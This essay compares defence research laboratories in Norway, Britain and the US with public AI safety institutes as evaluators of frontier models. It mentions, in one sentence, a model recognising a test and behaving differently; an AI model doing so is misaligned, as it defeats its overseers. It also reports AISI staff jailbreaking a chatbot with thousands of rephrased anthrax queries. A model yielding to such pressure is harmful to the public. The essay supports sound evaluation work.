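# Defence research institutes as a model for public AI safety evaluation

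## What are defence research institutes and AI safety institutes, and why compare them?

A defence research institute is a laboratory that a state owns or sponsors to research, test and advise on military technology. Private firms build most weapons, so a ministry buying a missile or a radar wants advice from people who can judge it and gain nothing from the sale. An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Private firms build these models too. Some governments have replaced "safety" with "security" in their institute's name. The defence laboratories mostly grew out of the Second World War and the Cold War, while the first AI safety institutes date from November 2023.

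Norway founded the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) in 1946 to do research for its armed forces and advise its defence ministry. Britain's equivalent is the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of the Ministry of Defence. The United States spreads this work across more organisations. Laboratories under contract to the Pentagon do much of the testing and advising, and they are closer equivalents to FFI than the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays others to do high-risk research and has no laboratories of its own. Some of these laboratories, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, are federally funded research centres (FFRDCs), which a private or non-profit operator runs under a long-term government contract that restricts its conflicts of interest. Others, such as the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, are university-affiliated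 research centres (UARCs), which hold long-term Defense Department contracts to maintain a particular expertise.

### Two institutes and their changing names

In April 2023 the British government set up a taskforce of officials on AI, modelled on the country's COVID-19 vaccine unit. In May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), he got each of them to agree to let the taskforce test new models before release. No other country had such a promise at the time. In November, at an international summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (AISI).

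*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), the institute's founding paper, gives AISI the job of testing advanced models, doing safety research and passing information between companies, officials and other countries. The paper also says that AISI is not a regulator, does not declare any system safe, and is not responsible for decisions to release one. It argues that the institute was needed because most tests of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, nobody outside could verify the results, and tests that bear on national security need secrets that only a government holds.

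The institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Parliament as science secretary that the new name better fitted the team's work on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and that the team does not rule on bias or free speech. The 2023 paper had listed biased outputs and discrimination among the things to test, so the stated remit narrowed when the name changed. Kyle also named Dstl as one of the institute's partners, so in Britain the two kinds of body are directly linked as well as comparable.

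The AI Security Institute (AISI) is large for its kind, but it has no legal powers and still tests only what companies agree to show it. It began with £100 million of public money. By mid-2026 it reported funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority use of public supercomputers. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the whole workforce at roughly 100, which is probably low, since the institute's own count leaves out its policy and operations teams. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the government promised another £120 million in October 2026. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the makers of the most powerful models, but IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* recorded that the government's legislative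 programme of May 2026 contained no AI bill.

The American institute has had a less settled history and has been renamed twice. The Biden administration founded it alongside the British one, as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to models before release. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* highlighted the removal of the word "safety", though FedScoop judged that the institute's main role was largely unchanged. The second renaming was unrelated to testing. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence"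 with "super intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) (Department of Commerce, 2026).

CAISSI's budget is $10 million a year. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), written by members of Congress who support the center, compares that with the $55 million NIST received for AI work and the $1.85 billion it received in total. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put the budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's, and reported in November that CAISSI had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers, running unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and checking foreign models for back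 doors. They also include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. That is an odd duty for an evaluator, because it makes CAISSI an advocate for the industry whose products it tests.

Classified testing is arranged separately. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, asks developers to give the government access to certain powerful models for up to 30 days before the first outside partners get them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the scheme as voluntary and short of a licence. Officials finished the detailed framework in August, but the White House had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September, or a month later, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement a de facto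 licensing system. That description has some merit, since the Congressional Research Service also notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. The US government can evidently stop a model, although CAISSI itself has no power to do so.

### One evaluation, from agreement to report

The models tested are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most have come from Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini families. A model at the frontier one spring may be ordinary by the next. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute said it looks for models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using the amount of computing power spent on training as one rough guide. It conceded that this method could miss other dangerous systems.

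A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of such a model by an outside body before its public release. It starts with an agreement, and the wording matters. In 2023 the companies promised Sunak "early or priority access" without settling what that meant. According to TIME, British officials first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained neural network. Access to the weights lets an evaluator examine a model far more closely than chatting with it does. The companies refused to hand over the weights, their most valuable property, and officials dropped the request once they saw that they could run their planned tests through a chat interface. But this left the models on company computers, where employees could in principle watch the tests and adjust a model to pass them. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of AISI's tests and not to require individual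 testers to identify themselves.

The developer then gives the testers access to the model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos but withheld it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The New York Times reported that AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in June that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable, a later Anthropic model, before their release.

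To decide what to test, AISI starts from a path to harm and works back to an ability that someone could measure. When testing whether a model could help a novice make a weapon, the prompts should read as a novice would write them, and the institute suggests taking them from real exchanges between novices and AI systems. Tests for cyber-attack have to cover several kinds of hacking, because AISI found that a model weak at one kind may be strong at another. Some abilities are too dangerous to test directly, so testers use a stand-in task and have to show, with the help of specialists, that success at it is evidence of the dangerous ability.

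The tests themselves come in three tiers of effort:

- Light tests are automatic. The model answers large sets of questions, and a second language model marks the answers against a scheme that human experts wrote. In other tasks the model works as an agent, with software tools, and must find a "flag" that the testers have hidden in a computer system. The tests take a few days, and one to two weeks with checking and reporting.
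- Standard tests follow where the light ones show a worrying rise in ability. Staff spend one to two weeks drawing out the model's best performance by hand, devising new attacks on its safeguards and reading individual successes and failures.
- Elevated tests can take several weeks. Specialists probe the model at length, and the institute may run a human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the AI and with existing tools such as an internet search.

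AISI described these tiers as a goal, so some models may not get all of them. Going by the tiers' durations, an American reviewer with 30 days could finish the light and standard tests but would have to rush a serious uplift study.

A score means little without a baseline, so the testers also give the tasks to other models and to people. The New York Times described a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI had just become able to complete it much faster. A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have failed to bring it out. A determined criminal with better prompts, extra training or better software around the model might succeed where the testers did not. AISI admitted that it had a long way to go before it could claim to measure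 anything close to a model's full ability.

Safeguards need a different test, because the testers already suspect that the model has the knowledge and want to know how hard it is to extract. The New York Times watched four AISI staff ask a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of variations of the question, and it eventually produced a list of materials and equipment with step-by-step instructions. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The institute told the newspaper that it has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested.

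The results go to the developer, who tries to fix the faults and reports back, and to the parts of government that need them, including the security agencies. The public learns of only some results. AISI released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. But TIME found in January 2025 that the institute often disclosed neither its results nor whether a company had acted on them, for security and intellectual property reasons. Its pre-release test of Google's Gemini Ultra became public only because three people told the magazine about it.

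After an AISI evaluation, the developer decides what to do. AISI does not think an evaluation can certify that a system is safe, because it considers the science too immature. A company or minister may weigh its report as evidence or ignore it.

### Institutes in other countries

Several other governments have set up similar bodies. The New York Times lists Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore. Most of these bodies sit inside an older agency or ministry, and their resources vary widely. The figures below mostly date from an institute's launch or first years.

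| Body | Host | Staff or budget | Legal power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| France: INESIA (2025) | The prime minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | No separate legal entity at launch; pools experts from four existing public bodies | None of its own |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute (2024) | Information-technology Promotion Agency | About 30 staff in 2025 | None |
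| South Korea: AI Safety Institute (2024) | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | About 30 staff planned at launch | None of its own |
| Canada: Canadian AI Safety Institute (2024) | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | C$50 million over five years | None |
| European Union: AI Office (2024) | European Commission | More than 125 staff in 2025, across all its work | Under the AI Act the Commission can demand information, evaluate models and fine developers |

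The European office is the exception, and it is a regulator as much as a laboratory. France is also unusual in placing its institute partly under officials whose main job is national defence.

### What the two have in common

In both fields the state has to judge a technology whose makers know it better than the state does. Missile makers have seen every failed trial and AI developers every stage of training, and both want a favourable verdict. The size of this gap in AI is disputed. AISI claims privileged access to the companies' development approaches, while The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers get no information about how the top models are trained.

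Defence ministries' answer to this problem is that the government must be an "intelligent customer", with enough expertise of its own to specify what it wants and judge what suppliers tell it. Officials must be able to follow an aircraft manufacturer's test data and notice what is missing from it, even if they could not build the aircraft. People generally learn to do that by doing research and testing themselves, which is why the ministries have laboratories. The founding paper for AISI does not use the phrase but rests on much the same idea: governments will make good policy on AI only if they understand it better than they do now.

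The analogy is weaker because governments do not have the same power as customers over AI developers. A defence ministry buys the weapon, often as the only lawful domestic buyer, and can write trials into the contract or refuse to pay. Frontier models are sold to everyone, so a government that dislikes one cannot put much pressure on the developer by cancelling an order. British officials understood early that they lacked a customer's usual leverage. TIME reports that after the quarrel over weights, they thought it far more important to keep the companies friendly than to press them and risk losing access.

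The comparison has to assess independence, technical depth and access separately, because a body can be strong on one and weak on another. Independence is the freedom to reach an unwelcome finding and report it to someone who can act. Technical depth is the skill to tell good evidence from bad. Access covers which parts of a system the evaluators may examine, when, and on whose terms. Gaining more of one may also mean losing some of another. AISI got much of its depth by hiring from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it gets its access by staying on good terms with the firms it tests.

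Trade-offs of that sort are how capture begins, which is when an evaluator drifts towards the interests of those it evaluates or those who pay it. The idea is best known from economics, where George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to gain control of the agencies that regulate them. Even without bribes, staff who hope for a job in the industry, or who need a company's cooperation next month, may soften their wording without quite noticing. A public evaluator can also drift towards the department that funds it and sets its tasks, if that department would rather not hear bad news. Some people in the AI institutes have taken precautions. Ian Hogarth, who chairs AISI, sold his shares in Anthropic after he joined. But CAISI's duty to resist foreign regulation, and a recent request that its staff report informally to the White House, increase the risk. These are conditions under which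 capture could happen, not evidence that anyone has altered a finding.

Few people have argued for the defence model at length, and the closest to a detailed proposal covers only one task. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that Executive Order 14409 lets the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard for a powerful model and decide which models meet it. She wanted the Pentagon to bring in federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), including MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors, while the agencies kept the final decision. FFRDCs' contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for income, and they already have staff with security clearances and secure buildings. Her proposal relies on existing defence laboratories, and it leaves open whether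 a country without them should model an AI institute on them. Answering that requires evidence from the documented record of the defence laboratories, including their failures, and from the AI institutes' first three years.

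## How do FFI, Dstl and the American defence laboratories work?

Norway and Britain each run one large defence laboratory inside government, while the United States contracts out much of the same work to universities and non-profit companies. Arms makers pay for very little of this work in any of the three countries. Working alongside firms on new weapons therefore threatens the laboratories' independence from industry more than funding does.

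### Norway's institute and its customers

FFI is legally part of the Norwegian state. The defence ministry's governing instruction for the institute, *Hovedinstruks for Forsvaret forskningsinstitutt* (2026), puts it directly under the ministry and makes it subject to the minister's orders. Since 1995 FFI has been an "administrative body with special powers", which are mainly financial. It may sell research and spend what it earns, whereas an ordinary Norwegian agency works within a gross budget that parliament sets.

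The institute has a board of seven or eight people, and the staff elect two of them. Members normally serve two-year terms, with at most four in a row. The board is FFI's highest authority and hires the managing director for six years, with one possible extension. But the ministry sets the director's pay and sends FFI a yearly letter with its goals and budget. The "independent" advice mentioned in the instruction therefore makes more sense as a promise about method, since the advice can hardly be independent of the minister. The minister may tell FFI what to study, but FFI's scientists are supposed to reach the answer.

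Most of FFI's work comes from customers within the defence sector. In its annual report for 2025, FFI counted 190 research projects, which typically last several years, and 277 shorter assignments. A research forum approves new projects, and it approved 40 in 2025. Its members come from the ministry, the armed forces, the agency that buys equipment, the agency that looks after military property, the national security authority, the defence college and FFI itself. Every project also has a council that follows the work, and each project ends with a written verdict on whether the customer found the results relevant, useful and on time. FFI reported high satisfaction. Customer satisfaction is a fair test of a research supplier but a poor test of an evaluator, who sometimes has to tell the customer that a favourite project will not work.

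FFI had 903 employees at the end of 2025 and an income of NOK 2.17 billion, roughly £160 million. The ministry's direct grant made up only 13.9% of this income. About another 24% came from the ministry in other forms, including money for long-term research. The armed forces and other defence agencies provided 48.4%. Civilian and public customers in Norway paid 5.3%, and foreign customers 5.0%.

Adjusted for defence prices, FFI's income rose by about a quarter in a year, but the research time it delivered to customers rose only from 544 to 557 staff-years. Most of the extra money was for Ukraine, and most of the Ukraine money paid for non-research activities that the government financed through FFI. Of the 557 staff-years, 430 went to the long projects and 127 to short assignments. The share for short assignments was larger than before, but FFI expects to reverse that within a few years.

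The projects range from sensors, missiles and underwater navigation to studies of how large the armed forces should be and what they should buy. In 2025 FFI's analysts gave the government material for revising its long-term defence plan. The institute's leaders wrote publicly that rearmament was costing more than the budget parliament had agreed in 2024, and that the forces' fighting ability needed urgent improvement. This was an unwelcome message for the government, but it doesn't show how FFI treats a weapon that it helped to design.

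The public sees only part of FFI's work. In 2025, FFI issued 176 reports and 86 notes for external readers, and about 70% of them were classified. Its scientists also published 51 peer-reviewed papers.

### A missile from need to navy

The anti-ship missiles that FFI developed with Kongsberg, Norway's main arms manufacturer, show how the institute works with the armed forces and industry. In the early 1960s the Norwegian navy had small, fast boats and a long coast to defend against much larger Soviet ships. A radar-guided missile could easily confuse a ship with the islets and cliffs around it, so FFI worked on one that would home in on the ship's heat. Kongsberg, which the state then owned outright, turned the research into a product, the navy tested it at sea, and it entered service as the Penguin missile in the early 1970s.

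By the 1990s warships had better defences, and the navy wanted a successor missile for the frigates and fast patrol boats it was planning. Kongsberg began full development in 1996. FFI contributed research on the seeker, the part of the missile that finds the target. The seeker uses an infrared camera and software that compares the camera's images with stored descriptions of ships, so that the missile can distinguish a particular warship from a ferry beside it. Norway ordered serial production in 2007, and the Naval Strike Missile entered service in 2012. A year later the Norwegian navy fired one with a live warhead at a retired frigate. The US Navy chose the missile in 2018, and Kongsberg has developed a related one, the Joint Strike Missile, for the F-35 fighter.

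The navy had the need and provided the firing trials, FFI did much of the underlying science, and Kongsberg handled the engineering, manufacturing and export sales. The collaboration continued after delivery, and FFI expects research with the United States, Germany and other allies to improve both missiles further. FFI has a similar history with NASAMS, an air defence system that Ukraine now uses, and credits its own researchers with developing and improving it.

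Hands-on development work is a good way to produce an intelligent customer. A scientist who has spent years developing a missile seeker knows which conditions defeat it, and can ask why a manufacturer's trials included no firings in fog. AI institutes find this kind of knowledge harder to gain because none of them helps train the frontier models it tests.

### Adviser and developer at once

FFI also advises the armed forces on what to buy, which creates a possible conflict of interest. If the navy asks whether to order more of the Norwegian missile or a foreign competitor, the people best able to answer may have worked on the Norwegian one for ten years. Their reputations and some of their future work are tied to it. This could influence even honest advice, because somebody has to choose the conditions for the comparison. A comparison in narrow fjords will favour a missile designed for fjords,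 while one on the open ocean may not.

The state has other interests in the success of Norwegian industry. It owns just over half of Kongsberg. FFI's duties under its 2025 instruction, as FFI quotes it, included helping Norwegian industry develop and doing work for it, as well as giving independent advice to political and military leaders. FFI also helps run LINC, a programme that introduces Norwegian technology companies to allied defence markets, especially the American one, and has assisted more than 33 companies since 2019. The instruction that took effect in January 2026 no longer lists industrial development among FFI's tasks. But FFI's purpose still combines research, development and innovation with independent advice, so the double role remains.

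In FFI's defence, a country of Norway's size may not have enough missile scientists for two institutes. If the ministry separated the advisers from the developers, the advisers could end up impartial but knowing little about missiles. I think this argument is largely right about missiles, but it supports combining the two roles only where expertise is that scarce. Combining them also makes the safeguards more important.

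The strongest safeguard is that FFI does not buy the equipment itself. According to Forsvarsdepartementet, the armed forces manage the investment plan and a separate agency, Forsvarsmateriell, buys the equipment. Finance ministry rules also require projects above a certain cost to pass an external quality check before they go to parliament. The check brings in people from outside the defence sector, who are well placed to question a budget or a missing alternative but probably less able to dispute what FFI tells them about a seeker.

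FFI also has ethical rules, which it rewrote in 2025. Its ethics work that year covered conflicts of interest, share purchases, outside positions, bullying and harassment, and it invites staff to workshops on ethics in dealing with business. Such rules can stop an adviser from owning Kongsberg shares, but they do much less to prevent bias that comes from pride in the missile.

Several bodies check FFI's work. An outside committee evaluates the quality of work and internal management of one research department a year. In 2025 it rated the department for strategic analysis and joint systems "Excellent" and "Very good", and made 23 recommendations. Norway's national audit office examines the accounts. FFI's internal auditors, who report to the board, rated its management systems just below the third of five maturity levels, meaning that parts of them were formal but the whole was not. None of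 these reviews was about the conflict between advising and developing, so they provide little evidence about it either way.

An AI institute would face a milder version of the problem if it helped a developer design a safeguard and later tested it. The testers would understand the safeguard unusually well but also want it to succeed. Giving the test to different staff would cost little and be much easier than finding a second team of missile scientists.

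### Dstl as a government agency

Dstl is an executive agency, which in Britain means a part of a ministry with its own chief executive, board and published accounts but no separate legal identity. It dates from 2001, when the government split up a larger research agency before selling most of it. Until 2017 Dstl was a trading fund, a public body that has to cover its costs from what it charges customers. It now receives its funding through the defence budget (Dstl, 2025), but still charges Ministry of Defence customers its cash running costs and other customers the full cost.

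Dstl took in £971 million in the year to March 2025, 93% of it from the ministry. About half the total came from the ministry's core science and technology programme. Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S), which buys equipment for the forces, paid £101 million. Customers outside the ministry paid £67 million, the largest being the Home Office. Dstl had more than 5,000 staff at the time. *From bomb‑proof pants to laser weapons* (2026), Dstl's history for its twenty-fifth anniversary, gives a figure of around 4,800.

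A non-executive chair heads Dstl's board, which monitors performance and risk. Ministry officials agree the targets. Requests for work pass through what Dstl calls a "single front door", where staff compare them with defence priorities and look for one piece of work that could serve several customers. Dstl says this has avoided some spending. The process also gives the laboratory a polite way to refuse customers, which an evaluator needs too.

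Dstl buys research as well as producing it. In 2024–25 its outside contracts and purchases, including materials and services, came to £416 million, or 43% of the science and technology it delivered. The research it subcontracted to companies, universities and foreign partners alone cost £336 million, or 34.9% of its total cost of sales. Dstl had aimed for more than 37.1%, and the share had been 42.4% a year earlier.

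The fall came from a shortage of money at the ministry, not a decision to bring work back in-house. Spending on outside delivery dropped by £146 million in a year, while Dstl's staff costs rose by £9 million. It is easier not to sign a contract than to dismiss specialist staff, so a ministry that relies on outsiders for part of its judgement should expect to lose that part first when money is short. Britain's AI Security Institute would face the same choice if it came to depend on outside testing firms.

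Most of the work kept in-house is work that companies cannot or should not do. Dstl handles chemical and biological defence, explosives and other sensitive subjects that few private suppliers cover. Its scientists identified the nerve agent Novichok within days of the 2018 Salisbury attack. Dstl also gives a great deal of advice, and estimates that its expertise shaped around 80% of the papers behind the Strategic Defence Review, the government's 2025 plan for the armed forces.

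But Dstl also develops weapons. It leads work with British industry on DragonFire, a high-energy laser, and a company called Ploughshare turns its inventions into commercial products. The objection to FFI's double role therefore applies to Dstl too. Dstl checks the technical quality of all its formal scientific outputs, and outside panels review the state of its skills. Like FFI's evaluations, these checks are better suited to finding poor science than to finding competent scientists who favour one option.

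Dstl publishes some of its research and offers a complete, downloadable list of those papers. Much of the rest goes only to Dstl's customers because of the subject matter.

### What became of Dstl after the 2025 review

The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 proposed a new Defence Research and Evaluation organisation. According to techUK's *Defence tech and the Strategic Defence Review*, the organisation would grow out of Dstl and the ministry's own science and technology team and focus on early-stage work. A separate body, UK Defence Innovation, would find and quickly buy commercial products.

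Answering for the ministry that month, Eagle (2025), in *Defence*, limited the new organisation to work that had to be done in government: early research that officials must lead, national capabilities that the market would not sustain, and enough knowledge to keep the ministry an intelligent customer for science and technology. The list was sensible, but Eagle gave no date or legal form for the organisation. In September another minister, Pollard (2025), in *Defence*, told Parliament that the ministry had still not decided on a form and might keep the Dstl name.

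Dstl had already joined the National Armaments Director Group, which also contains DE&S, in April 2025. When asked in October what the group would do, Pollard (2025) replied in *National Armaments Director Group* that it was still being designed. DE&S's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026) describes a single framework for the ministry's science, buying, exports and support. DE&S finished joining it on 1 April 2026 and remains an executive agency for the following year. Dstl also stopped hosting the Defence and Security Accelerator, which funds outside inventors, when UK Defence Innovation absorbed it, according to techUK's *MOD launches UK Defence Innovation and StratCom renamed* (2025).

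Dstl was still using its own name at its anniversary in mid-2026. On 28 October, the ministry appointed Anthony Reeves, from the consultancy Deloitte, as its first director general for innovation. According to EconoTimes' *UK Names Anthony Reeves to Lead National Armaments Innovation Area*, he will lead an area that brings together teams from Dstl, UK Defence Innovation and two other bodies, with about 4,800 experts and scientists between them, the same number Dstl had given for itself alone a few months earlier. Either one of the figures is imprecise or some of Dstl's staff have gone elsewhere. The article does not mention the name Defence Research and Evaluation, and the reorganisation may have replaced that idea.

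The laboratory now belongs to the same ministry group as the people who buy and export weapons, under one director. This should help scientists raise objections before a contract is signed. But a project's manager and its most knowledgeable critic now share a boss who has reasons to want the project delivered. The AI Security Institute is in a similar position because its parent department is also responsible for helping the British AI industry grow.

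### The American arrangement

The United States separates the organisation that pays for risky research from the laboratories that check it. DARPA spends about $4 billion a year and has a little over 200 government staff. Around 100 are programme managers, who usually stay for only a few years. A manager describes a problem, invites proposals, and pays several competing teams from universities and companies, which DARPA calls performers, to work on it.

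At the end of each phase, the manager decides which teams to keep. The performers' own results are not much use for this, since each team wants to stay in the programme and can choose the conditions that make its system look best. So DARPA often hires another laboratory as the test team. The testers decide how to measure success, build a test that the performers have not seen, run it and report to DARPA. DARPA does not normally let an organisation both advise it on a programme and compete in it.

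Many of these test teams come from the federally funded research centres and university-affiliated laboratories. The Pentagon sponsors ten of the federally funded centres. Section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's purchasing rulebook, governs these centres and is meant to make them independent by contract.

A centre must meet a long-term research need that neither government staff nor ordinary contractors could meet as well. A university, non-profit organisation or company may run it, but it must be autonomous or a clearly separate unit of its parent. The rule encourages long relationships because continuity attracts good people and lets them learn the sponsor's problems. Each agreement can last up to five years. Before renewing it, the sponsor must review whether it still needs the centre, whether anyone else could do the job, and how well the centre has kept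 its objectivity and independence. The renewal then needs approval from the head of the sponsoring agency.

In return for this security, the centre accepts considerable restrictions. It has unusual access to government and supplier information, and must act "in the public interest with objectivity and independence", be free of organisational conflicts of interest and keep its sponsor fully informed of its affairs. It may not compete with private companies for ordinary federal contracts. It can work for other customers only if its agreement allows this, and for another federal agency only when the private sector cannot do the work.

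Under these terms, a centre will never sell a radar, so it has little reason to talk down someone else's. But the ban on competing does not have to cover the parent organisation's other businesses, so a careful sponsor needs to look at the parent too. The terms also protect a centre much less from the Pentagon than from industry, because a centre that can earn little elsewhere depends heavily on the sponsor that renews its agreement.

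MIT has run Lincoln Laboratory, one of these centres, since 1951. The Pentagon's research and engineering office is its main sponsor, and a committee of its defence sponsors reviews its programme every year. It employs more than 4,000 people and receives over $1 billion a year, nearly all from the federal government. Much of the work is on radar, missile defence, communications and cyber security. The laboratory builds and tests prototypes, then leaves production to industry. Its researchers publish openly where they can, but a large part of the work is classified.

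The Applied Physics Laboratory is larger, with more than 8,000 staff and roughly $2 billion a year. Founded in 1942, it is a unit of Johns Hopkins University with its own board. The Navy is its traditional sponsor, but it also works for other parts of the Pentagon and for NASA. As a university-affiliated centre, it does not come under section 35.017. The Pentagon awards such centres their contracts without competition and expects similar objectivity from them, but it is less strict about their competing for other work and generally lets them bid for research contracts. DARPA can therefore use them somewhat more readily to carry out research, though this leaves them slightly more exposed to conflicts of interest when they evaluate the work of others.

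### Lincoln Laboratory tests the intrusion detectors

In the late 1990s DARPA was paying several research groups to build intrusion detectors, programs that watch a computer network for signs of attack. In 1998 it had Lincoln Laboratory test the detectors against one another.

Traffic from a real network would have contained private messages, and nobody could have been certain which parts were hostile, so Lincoln built a test network. It imitated a government site with hundreds of users, and Lincoln launched more than 300 attacks of 38 kinds against it. The groups received seven weeks of recorded traffic with the attacks marked, to develop their systems on. They then had to find the attacks in two further weeks of unmarked traffic. Some kinds of attack appeared only in those last two weeks, which let Lincoln test whether a system could detect new kinds of attack or only those it had already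 seen.

Six groups took part. Lincoln counted false alarms as well as detections, because a program that labels everything an attack detects every attack but is useless. At ten false alarms a day, the best systems detected between 63% and 93% of attacks of familiar kinds. The best of them missed roughly half of the attacks that used new ways to break in from outside or put a machine out of service. Lincoln concluded that researchers should stop extending their lists of known attacks and look for ways to detect unknown ones, a conclusion that a performer would be unlikely to volunteer about its own product.

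Lincoln repeated the exercise in 1999 with more kinds of attack, and the data became a standard resource for the field. But John McHugh, a computer security researcher, argued in 2000 that Lincoln had never shown that its artificial traffic resembled real traffic, so the false alarm rates might mean little outside the test. In 2003 Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan of the Florida Institute of Technology found that, in many of the 1999 attacks, a routine field in the packet headers held values that hardly ever appeared in the ordinary traffic. These values came from the way Lincoln had set up its machines and had nothing to do with hacking. A detector that relied on them could score well in the test but would be no use on a real network.

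DARPA's testers were highly skilled and had no product to sell, but their test was still partly wrong. Outsiders could find the fault because Lincoln had released the data. AI evaluators have even more reason to worry about such clues, because a capable model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

The Applied Physics Laboratory did a similar job for DARPA in 2020, when eight teams entered software pilots in a series of simulated dogfights. The laboratory supplied the simulation and wrote several of the opponents. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot by five fights to none. That result depended on the simulation's rules, which gave the software perfect information about the other aircraft's position.

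In both programmes the testers were independent of the performers but not of DARPA, which chose and paid the testers and decided what to do with their results. This is probably good enough for deciding which research to keep funding, since DARPA mostly harms itself if it ignores a bad score. A public evaluation of a finished weapon or AI model would need more than this, because ignoring a bad score would harm other people.

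### The three models compared

The figures for FFI are for 2025. Those for Dstl's money are for the year to March 2025, and the American ones are approximate.

| | FFI | Dstl | Lincoln Laboratory and the Applied Physics Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | State administrative body with special powers | Executive agency | Contract laboratories: one federally funded centre, one university-affiliated centre |
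| Owner or operator | Norwegian state, under the defence ministry | UK Ministry of Defence | MIT; Johns Hopkins University |
| Board | Seven or eight members, two elected by staff | Own board with a non-executive chair | University oversight; a sponsors' committee reviews Lincoln's programme |
| Who sets the tasks | Ministry, armed forces and other defence agencies | Ministry of Defence and other government customers | Pentagon sponsors and other agencies, including DARPA |
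| Who pays | Mostly the ministry and defence agencies; 13.9% as a direct grant | 93% from the Ministry of Defence | Almost entirely the federal government |
| Staff | 903 | About 4,800 in mid-2026 | More than 4,000; more than 8,000 |
| Yearly income | NOK 2.17 billion | £971 million | Over $1 billion; roughly $2 billion |
| Publication | 51 peer-reviewed papers; about 70% of reports and notes classified | A public list of released research; much goes only to customers | Open papers where sponsors allow; much classified |
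| Main work | Research, development with industry, advice on plans and purchases | Research in-house and under contract, advice, sensitive testing, some development | Research, prototypes and testing, including tests of DARPA's performers |
| Main protection from industry | Another agency buys; ethics rules; little income from firms | Public funding; technical quality checks | Contract terms on conflicts of interest; Lincoln may not compete with companies |
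| Main weakness | Advises on weapons it helped develop | Shares a director with the weapons buyers | Depends on the sponsor for renewal |

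## Who can overrule or weaken an evaluator?

An evaluator can lose its independence even if nobody alters its findings. Control is usually exercised through five powers: to appoint and dismiss the evaluator's head, set its budget, choose its tasks, block publication, and decide who receives its reports. Somebody has to hold each power, so no evaluator is independent of everyone. How independent it is in practice depends on whether the holders of these powers want a particular result, and whether anyone can make them explain their decisions.

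Some of these five powers are easier to use unnoticed than others. A dismissal makes the news, while a budget cut can look like an ordinary saving. The choice of tasks is the hardest to notice, because a test that nobody ordered produces no result to suppress. Blocking publication keeps a finding from outsiders, while control over circulation can keep it even from the one official who might have acted on it. Suppliers seldom hold any of these powers formally, but in the 1950s the US Air Force delegated much of its judgement about missiles to a company whose owners wanted to be suppliers themselves.

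### From Ramo-Wooldridge to the Aerospace Corporation

In 1954 the Air Force began a crash programme to build Atlas, its first intercontinental missile. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the programme, doubted that an aircraft company could manage the science, and he had too few scientists of his own. He turned to Ramo-Wooldridge, which two engineers from Hughes Aircraft had founded a year earlier with money from Thompson Products, a maker of car and aircraft parts. Ramo-Wooldridge took charge of "systems engineering and technical direction". It helped the Air Force write specifications and judge proposals, then directed the technical work of the companies that built the missile's parts.

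This gave the firm a close view of its future rivals' designs. The Air Force saw the danger and barred Ramo-Wooldridge from making hardware for the missiles it advised on. But the founders wanted to manufacture, as Thompson already did. The firm put its missile advisers into a separate division, Space Technology Laboratories. When Ramo-Wooldridge and Thompson merged in 1958, the division became a subsidiary with its own board. By then it was also building space probes. Aircraft companies complained that they had to show their work to a firm that might bid against them the following year.

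A House subcommittee investigated in 1959 and recommended turning the laboratories into a non-profit institute. In June 1960 the Air Force instead sponsored a new non-profit company, the Aerospace Corporation, to advise on new missile and space programmes. It had no shareholders and no products to sell. Many of the laboratories' engineers moved to it. The merged parent, later called TRW, kept the laboratories and became a major builder of satellites.

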